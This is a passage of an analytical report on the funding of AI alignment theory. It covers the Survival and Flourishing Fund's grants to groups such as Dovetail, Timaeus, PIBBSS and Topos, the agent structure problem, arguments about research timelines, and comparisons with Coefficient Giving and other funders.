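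Theorists could also apply to Lightcone Commons, whose first round was open until 23 August 2026, four months after SFF's deadline, with recommendations due around 23 October. Independent theorists don't need to find a charity to receive the grant, as they do with SFF, because the platform arranges one if their work qualifies. Its first evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Mowshowitz, all of whom know the field. Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million, on condition that other donors matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million. A theorist missing from SFF's 2026 list may therefore still receive money from the same two donors through Lightcone Commons.

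### Dovetail and the structure of agents

Dovetail, led by Alex Altair, is best known for work on the agent structure problem. Scott Garrabrant, one of the theorists who left MIRI in 2024, had earlier summarised the problem as whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. An agent-like architecture has one part that represents the world, another that represents a goal, and a third that uses both to choose actions. If every sufficiently competent system had to contain these parts, researchers would have a reason to look for them in a trained network, and might be able to read the network's goal before it acted on it.

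Without further conditions, a system can behave exactly like a planner but do no planning. Suppose a system receives one of ten signals at each of 20 steps and must respond every time. A lookup table that lists the right response to every possible history would behave exactly like the best planner. The table would need more than 10²⁰ entries, whereas a program that plans might fit on a few pages.

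That suggests adding a limit on size. The conjecture is then roughly that a system that does well across many environments, and is far shorter than a lookup table, almost certainly has the structure of an agent. To turn this into a theorem, researchers have to specify which environments count and how to score performance. They also have to define a measure of how agent-like a system's internal structure is, which is most of the difficulty.

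The "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, supplies part of what such a theorem would need. It proves that the simplest of the best controllers always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. That is not much of a model, so the result is weaker than the claim people often take it to make, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Wentworth later strengthened the result by having the controller store its observations before it learns what its task is.

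In a simple version of the stronger argument, a machine sees some evidence about tomorrow's weather, stores a note, and discards the evidence. Somebody then offers it a ticket that pays a dollar if a particular event happens. The machine couldn't predict which event or price the person would choose when it stored the note, and it now has only that note to use in judging the offer.

Suppose the machine makes the best choice for every event and every price. Take two pieces of evidence, x and y, that give some event different probabilities, say 20% after x and 70% after y. A ticket at 45 cents is a bad purchase after x and a good one after y. If the machine stored the same note in both cases, it would make the same choice both times and be wrong once. So its notes must differ whenever the probabilities differ, which means the note determines the probability of every event. To choose this well,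 the machine must therefore store a complete set of beliefs about the weather.

The note doesn't need to contain anything more. If a falling barometer and a dark sky imply the same probabilities for everything, the machine doesn't need to record which one it detected.

The result also holds approximately when the machine makes small mistakes. Suppose its choices are never more than 5 cents worse, on average, than the best available choice, and it never chooses at random. Two pieces of evidence can then share a note only if the probabilities they imply differ by at most 10 percentage points. This is because, at a price halfway between the two probabilities, the machine must choose wrongly in one of the two cases, which costs half the difference.

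This is a real link between behaviour and structure, but it falls well short of the agent structure conjecture:

- It shows that the machine has beliefs, and is silent on whether it has a goal or a planner. The goal is the part that matters most for safety.
- It needs a wide range of tasks. If the only ticket on offer were for rain at 50 cents, the machine could get by with a single yes or no.
- The note could be in any form, including a scrambled one. A researcher might know that a network must contain certain information and still be unable to find it.
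- A lookup table from evidence to notes would satisfy the theorem as well as a compact program would, so the result doesn't rule out the original counterexample.

A full theorem would have to deal with all four and also apply to networks that are trained on a limited range of tasks and perform unevenly. Partial progress by Dovetail might still show researchers which properties of training make a readable goal more or less likely. The grant is for general support, and it is unclear from the grant record whether the Recommenders were betting on such progress, on the people involved, or on the group's training of new researchers.

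### The argument about time

Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz has repeatedly expressed concern that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. A donor who believes that has to ask whether slow research can still matter, which Soares and Yudkowsky had already come to doubt by 2024. By 2026 there was a further objection that if AI systems can soon do alignment research themselves, a theorem that takes people five years might take AI a few weeks, and a donor would do better to spend the money on making sure those systems are trustworthy.

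Some defenders reply that nobody knows when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The median forecast in MIRI's 2023 staff poll was about 2032. A theory that needed eight more years from 2026 would miss that date, but a median leaves half the probability on later dates. If a donor thinks the theory has a one in four chance of being ready in time, the project is worth a quarter of what it would be worth with no deadline. It should still get money if, with no deadline, it would be more than four times as valuable as the alternatives.

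This reply is weaker than it looks, because finishing the theory isn't enough. Somebody would also have to show that it applies to real networks and build tools on it, and each of those steps takes time and could fail. If they took another three years, a donor would need to consider the chance of having eleven years, not eight. But a donor should care most about the futures in which money makes a difference. A donor who thinks nothing would help if advanced AI arrived in 2028 can largely ignore that possibility when choosing between projects, which makes slow research look better.

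Support for a halt strengthens the case in the same way. If governments stopped the development of more capable systems for ten years, theorists would have that much longer to work. Moskovitz's gifts to MIRI and PauseAI Global therefore fit with his theory grants, whether or not he planned it that way. But the gifts would give theorists this extra time only if a halt happened, which MIRI itself considered very unlikely.

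The other main reply is that even if automation comes soon, machines will need well-posed problems. Whether this is right depends on which parts of research the machines can do. Suppose a programme needs six years of work to find the right definitions and four years to prove theorems about them, and then machines arrive that work 20 times as fast as people. The table shows how much longer the programme would take, with and without three years of earlier human work on the definitions.

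| What the machines can do | No earlier human work | Three years of earlier human work |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs only | 6.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Proofs and definitions | 6 months | About 4 months |

Three years of work now saves three years later if the machines can only prove theorems, but about eight weeks if they can also find good definitions. In the first case, the work may be the most useful thing a theorist could do. The dispute over theory funding is largely about which assumption is right, although people often frame it as an argument about dates.

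Proofs are the easier part of theory to delegate, because a computer can check them whoever wrote them. This also makes theory one of the safer kinds of research to delegate to a system that nobody fully trusts. James Payor's work on verified software relies on this kind of checking. SFF's 2026 evaluators recommended up to $75,000 for a Stanford project with a related aim. The project uses Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs.

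No such check exists for definitions. If the formula in Tamsin Leake's QACI proposal had picked out the unread backup file, a proof checker would not have detected the error, because it would have been in how the formula related to the world. If an AI system proposed a definition of "agent" or "goal" with a similar flaw, people would need their own understanding of the subject to notice it. That is a good argument for having theorists available when automated research begins, even if machines do most of the work after that.

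Critics can answer that the same argument would justify funding almost any field, and that theorists have been looking for the right definitions for well over a decade. If experts still can't agree that a problem is well posed, another three years may not produce anything that machines could use. A system that could replace researchers in all their work could also, almost by definition, choose its own problems, so only the second row of the table would matter.

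Even then, saving eight weeks could be worth paying for if a company had to decide during those weeks whether to trust its newest system. The value would depend on how much that decision relied on theory, and no AI company has committed to delaying such a decision until a theorem is proved.

This disagreement bears directly on Dovetail, because most of the work left on its question is to define what counts as an agent's structure and how to measure it. Someone who expects machines to be good at proofs but poor at choosing concepts should therefore think Dovetail one of the better uses of a million dollars in the round, while someone who expects them to be good at both soon should think it among the worst.

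## Whether SFF was the main backstop

A backstop is a funder that keeps work going when other donors decline to pay for it. If SFF was a backstop for alignment theory, its grants should have continued from year to year and supplied much of its grantees' income. Some should have funded projects that other donors had turned down, and the groups SFF dropped should have struggled.

### Continuity from year to year

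These amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main table and leave out the Initiative Committee's grants.

| Recipients | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Core** | $55,000 | $103,000 | $1,667,000 | $1,929,000 |
| ACS | $58,000 | $64,000 | $706,000 | $1,580,000 |
| PIBBSS | $186,000 | $0 | $1,014,000 | $564,000 |
| Timaeus | $455,000 | $343,000 | $276,000 | $829,000 |
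| Topos Institute | $73,000 | $213,000 | $220,000 | $643,000 |
| **Adjacent** | $772,000 | $620,000 | $2,216,000 | $3,616,000 |
| Adjacent, unconditional part | $772,000 | $620,000 | $690,000 | $2,172,000 |

Core recipients got 96% of their four-year total in the last two years. The 2023 figure is too low because it omits most of the Lightspeed money, but correcting it makes the funding look less steady. Core recipients were due $979,000 in 2023 on the fuller count, so their funding fell by almost 90% in 2024. A backstop would have been most useful that year, when MIRI parted with its theorists.

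The adjacent groups' total more than tripled in 2025, but nearly all of the increase was in Matching Pledges. Their unconditional funding hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, then tripled in 2026, when Moskovitz supplied almost half of it.

Adjacent groups could rely fairly well on repeat SFF grants when planning their budgets. In ten of eleven cases, an adjacent group with a grant one year had another the next year, and the exception was PIBBSS in 2024. Core recipients had another grant the next year in only four of eight cases.

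One of the four core gaps came from a withdrawn grant rather than from the evaluators. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that funds mostly small projects, reports that SFF recommended a grant to John Wentworth in 2026 and publicly withdrew it on 3 October, three days after announcing the results. SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the Funders would not pay the rest of the recommendation. The bulletin does not quote the statements.

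The 2026 evaluators therefore wanted to give core work more than the current table shows. The round's total fell by about $1.4 million in the first half of October. If Wentworth's grant accounted for the whole drop, the evaluators had recommended about $3.3 million for core recipients. The grant could have been much smaller, since SFF warns that other recommendations may change too.

Topos has the longest record of any core or adjacent group, and its grants have varied enormously.

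| Round | Recommended for Topos |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $295,000 |
| Early 2021 | $0 |
| Late 2021 | $450,000 |
| Early 2022 | $397,000 |
| Late 2022 | $653,000 |
| Early 2023 | $69,000 |
| Late 2023 | $4,000 |
| 2024 | $213,000 |
| 2025 | $220,000, of which $20,000 conditional |
| 2026 | $643,000, of which $418,000 conditional |

The $4,000 came a year after the institute's largest grant. A Speculation Grant replaced it, so Topos was due about $70,000 in that round, still nearly 90% less than the year before. Topos may have asked for less, but a change of evaluators is at least as likely an explanation, because an institute's work rarely changes that much in a year.

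Topos's unconditional funding has since been steady, at $213,000, $200,000 and $225,000. The Freedom Track supplied all of the 2024 grant and nearly all of the 2025 one, and at least two of the track's three members served in both years. Some of this stability may simply have come from that overlap in membership.

### SFF's share of grantees' income

Timaeus is the clearest case of a theory group that once depended on SFF. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus's first funding was $143,000 in August 2023 from Manifund's "regrantors", people who choose grants on the platform's behalf. SFF's $455,000 followed that autumn and made up about 76% of the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023.

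SFF and Manifund both gave again in 2024. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, then became the main supporter. Manifund counts two Coefficient grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025, which probably correspond to the smaller of Manifund's figures. SFF's $276,000 was 7% of the known total if Manifund is right, or 15% if only the January grants count. SFF's share was lower still if Timaeus did not collect all of its Matching Pledge.

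In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That September, SFF's evaluators recommended another $829,000 for Timaeus, less than 1% of the maximum Coefficient Giving grant, though applications had closed in April, before the merger became public.

For the other adjacent groups, the terms of the Matching Pledges set a rough upper limit on SFF's share of funding. PIBBSS could collect its full 2025 recommendation only by raising $994,000 elsewhere. SFF would then provide 51% of the combined money, and any other income would lower that share. If PIBBSS raised only $100,000, SFF would give it $120,000, or 55% of a much smaller total.

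| Recipient | Year | From SFF | Other money | SFF's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | 2023 | $455,000 | $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors | 76% |
| Timaeus | 2025 | $276,000 | About $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving | At most 7% |
| PIBBSS | 2025 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 needed for the full match | At most 51% |
| ACS | 2025 | $706,000 | $204,000 needed for the full match | At most 78% |
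| Topos Institute | 2025 | $220,000 | $20,000 needed for the full match | At most 92% |
| CORAL | 2025 | $140,000 | Not in SFF's records | Not calculable from them |
| Dovetail | 2026 | $1,019,000 | Not in SFF's records | Not calculable from them |

The limits for PIBBSS, ACS and Topos assume that each group collected its full pledge. They are loose, especially for Topos, which had to raise very little and may have raised much more. SFF may therefore have supplied much less than 92% of Topos's income.

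SFF doesn't publish its grantees' accounts, so its records don't show how much CORAL or Dovetail depends on it. A million dollars is a lot for a small group, and losing it would probably affect Dovetail. But the grant dates only from 2026, so Dovetail did its earlier work without money from SFF's evaluators.

Sam Eisenstat is the core recipient most likely to have depended on SFF long term. SFF recommended $1,196,000 for him over three consecutive rounds, starting within months of when his team at MIRI ended, though he may have other donors. MIRI never depended on SFF in this period. Even SFF's $1,607,000 pledge was only about a tenth of what MIRI raised in its 2025 fundraiser and the large gifts that followed.

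### Funding what others declined

A list of grants can't show which other donors had already refused the recipients. The closest thing to a test came in 2024, when MIRI's theorists sought funding. SFF's list that year included Eisenstat but not Abram Demski, who may not have applied. Still, SFF's response amounted to half a percent of the round, which is small for a fund known for rescuing this kind of work.

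There is some evidence that SFF evaluators look for gaps left by other funders. A commenter on Manifund's post recalls reading that evaluators were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to support it. A backstop should behave roughly this way, since money goes further when it funds work nobody else would. The commenter thought the result was particularly bad, though understandable given how the process works.

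SFF's evaluators have to guess what other funders will do. Manifund calls the general problem "funder chicken", in which each donor saves money by waiting for someone else to pay. Suppose a theory group needs $300,000 and SFF's evaluators leave it out because they expect Coefficient Giving to fund it. Coefficient usually finds projects through its own research, not applications, so it might never look at the group. The group would then get nothing, even if each funder would have paid had it known the other wouldn't.

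The commenter who recalled this also proposed a remedy, in which a project would use part of a large funder's grant to repay the small donor who funded it first. If a small fund gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gave it $500,000, the project would return $50,000 to the small fund. Small donors would then have a reason to support projects they expected larger donors to like. SFF's Speculation Grants already work somewhat like this, because a panel's approval can restore or increase a Speculator's budget. But this happens only within SFF, so a Speculator gets nothing back if Coefficient later takes over the funding.

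SFF was an early funder of Timaeus rather than a backstop. The group was new, so it did not need rescuing, and Manifund's regrantors had already taken the first risk. SFF then provided most of the group's funding until a much larger donor arrived. This was valuable, and perhaps more useful than sustaining a group that nobody else would ever fund.

Manifund values such early grants by treating them as shares in a company. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. By the same arithmetic, SFF's $455,000 would now be worth about $24 million. This figure measures how well a grantee attracted later money, which may have little to do with whether its theory is right. Manifund also has an interest in the result, since the calculation favours a regranting programme it ran. Even so, the example is fair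 evidence that SFF's early grants had some lasting effect.

Matching Pledges are close to the opposite of a backstop, because they pay out only when other donors give. If everyone else had turned PIBBSS down in 2025, SFF would have owed it $20,000 of the $1,014,000. Pledges made up 69% of the adjacent groups' money that year and 40% in 2026. Core recipients had no pledges in either year, so SFF's support for them did not depend on other donors. On this test, the core grants of 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence that SFF acts as a backstop for theory.

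### What happened to groups that SFF dropped

Several groups and researchers kept working through gaps in their SFF funding. PIBBSS had no grant in 2024, but its plans in 2025 were large enough to attract a million-dollar recommendation. James Payor also had no grant in 2024, and Topos survived the collapse of its grants in 2023. Demski was still publishing research in 2025. All of them evidently had savings or other donors, or were willing to work for little pay.

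Orthogonal is the only core recipient from 2023 that never returned to the list. It was due $713,000 that year from Lightspeed and SFF together, so it may have operated on that money for some time. Its absence from later rounds could mean that it closed, changed its plans, or had enough support elsewhere.

These cases make SFF look less essential than its reputation suggests, but they are a biased sample. A group that closed after losing its grant would be missing from later lists, and so would a theorist who took a job at an AI company. Looking only at who stayed in the field can also miss lost research time, such as six months a researcher spent applying for jobs and grants.

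David Lorell and CORAL will be a better test. They received $370,000 between them in 2025 and have no entry in 2026. If CORAL shrinks next year without finding another donor, that would be decent evidence that it relied on SFF, particularly if it also applied in 2026 and SFF turned it down.

### What other funders spent on theory

The funders in Manifund's bulletin gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals include some double counting. SFF accounted for about 6% of the 2025 total and 3.5% of the expected 2026 total. None of the funders reports a separate total for theory in the bulletin, so most of the amounts below are upper limits on what theorists received.

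| Funder | All AI safety, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Theory-related money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | $3.9 million in 2025 and $5.5 million in 2026, core and adjacent together |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | About $3.5 million to Timaeus in 2025; up to $160 million to Resolution in 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million | No separate figure in the bulletin |
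| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | No list of grantees by 1 November 2026 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | No separate figure in the bulletin |

Coefficient Giving is the larger funder of adjacent theory. Its grants to Timaeus alone in 2025 were larger than SFF's $2,216,000 for all four adjacent groups. In 2026 its grant to Resolution was up to 29 times what SFF recommended for core and adjacent groups combined. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and the organisation's need for computing power.

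Not all of that money will go to theory. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up both theoretical and experimental work, and it wants "higher-confidence alignment", meaning stronger grounds for believing that a system is safe. Researchers who study agents in general, without reference to trained networks, might be able to get little of the money. The base includes a small budget for outside alignment research, which could fund a few of them.

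SFF's lead in core work is easier to defend, but Coefficient Giving would have matched SFF's core grants in 2025 if it had given 0.41% of its $409 million to agent foundations. Manifund warns that Coefficient's public database is incomplete. It omits the Resolution grant and $10 million for an institute that the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

The Long-Term Future Fund made 20 AI safety grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million in total. Even if all of that money had gone to agent foundations, it would have been less than SFF's seven core grants. The fund's average grant was $60,000, compared with $238,000 for SFF's core grants, but $60,000 can support a beginner for a year, and beginners are the least likely to have an SFF Recommender's backing.

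Some of the fund's money came through SFF, including $2,092,000 in 2021 and $692,000 in the second half of 2023. The totals for core and adjacent groups exclude this money, so any of it that reached theorists counts only as the fund's spending.

*A qualitative case for LTFF* argued that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) filled gaps because other funding programs, such as OpenAI's Fast Grants, often last only a short time and have large minimum grants. In August 2026 the LTFF announced that it was closing. It planned to spend its remaining roughly $2.8 million mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it.

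The largest source outside this circle is the Alignment Project, a pooled fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Manifund puts the pool at more than £27 million, and Resolution at £30 million. Either figure is several times SFF's theory grants in 2026, though the pool covers all kinds of alignment research. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million and mentions conceptual approaches as work that people outside the leading companies can pursue.

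The Alignment Project may change, because some of the people behind it have left. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team joined with Timaeus to start Resolution. Public money for theory has also come from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has funded mathematical work on AI safety.

Some private donors have interests close to agent foundations. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that expected to give up to $100 million in 2026, wants to support research on cooperation between advanced AI systems. Payor's work on programs that read each other's code might qualify. But Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't answer most proposals, so a theorist its staff don't already know has little chance of getting a grant.

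The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on whether an AI system will accept correction, is much smaller. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Some of the other applications were surely weak, but the number of applicants suggests that many people would do this kind of research if they were paid. By the end of September 2026, the fund had also awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

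### Depending on SFF

Until 2026, a theorist who depended on SFF depended mainly on Tallinn. Moskovitz's arrival as an SFF funder reduced that dependence, but he is also one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and both men fund Lightcone Commons. A theorist who applied to SFF, Coefficient and Lightcone Commons could still be relying on the decisions of two men.

The timing of the rounds is a separate problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two general rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and one a year after that. A group that narrowly missed a grant in early 2022 could try again within months, but one that missed in 2024 had to wait until 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), a round generally takes six to eight months from launch to the announcement of results.

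That is a long time for a small research group. Timaeus once had only six months of funding left, and in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* it asked donors to help extend this to about a year. It promised to apply its research to "immediate, real-world safety concerns" and eventually to tests of AI models. Those may have been good projects, but the appeal also shows how a shortage of money can push a theory group towards work that donors will recognise quickly.

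Speculation Grants ease the problem, because Speculators approve them throughout the year. Manifund reports that each Speculator has roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give, and that their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Three of the 2025 core recipients got most of their money through these grants. A charity usually has its money within about 20 working days of approval, but checks can add one to three months.

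Changing panels make it hard to plan more than a year ahead. SFF openly accepts that the outcome of each round depends on who reviews it, but says that applicants who reapply will probably get new reviewers, who may like what the last panel didn't.

Both sides have a point. Suppose each panel has an even chance of funding a particular theorist, roughly the rate at which core recipients have kept their grants. Over three independent rounds, the theorist has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one grant and a 12.5% chance of getting all three. If one permanent panel with fixed opinions made every decision, half of theorists would get all three grants and the other half would get none. Changing panels therefore spread the money more widely but make it less reliable for each person. This helps a newcomer who has another job to fall back on, but hurts someone with a salary to pay every month.

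Individual evaluators have also gained power. In 2026 the Freedom Track directed $31.22 million, almost half of the round and far more than SFF had expected. If the track had its usual three members, each directed about $10.4 million on average. Main Track members directed about $2.2 million each, assuming there were still six of them. Replacing a single Freedom Track member could therefore change a theory group's income a great deal.

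Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, the company that handles much of SFF's practical work, wrote in September 2026 that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC did not go ahead with some applications even though evaluators had recommended them.

SFC had also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. SFC says the panel cannot approve or veto grants, and that its earlier messages wrongly implied it could. The four members SFC has named are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All four have received money through SFF, so organisations that may compete for grants are also commenting on them. None of the four is an agent foundations group. Manifund's account does not show whether any theory grant was under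 review.

SFF uses Matching Pledges to try to win its grantees other supporters and to defer partly to outside donors on how much a group should receive. A recipient can collect part of a pledge, so raising half of the target brings in half of the match. MIRI's successful fundraiser shows that the idea can work for an organisation with hundreds of supporters.

Matching may work less well for theory groups now that Moskovitz is a Funder, because gifts from Funders, or from anything they fund, don't count towards a match. When Tallinn was the only Funder, a grant from Coefficient Giving could count if it arrived in time. In 2026 the same rule seems to exclude such a grant, because Moskovitz is one of Coefficient's two main donors. Money that he or Tallinn gives through Lightcone Commons would not count either. The adjacent groups have $1,444,000 in pledges to claim from the 2026 round, and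 if SFF applies the rule as written, they must raise the matching donations without help from the largest funder in the field.
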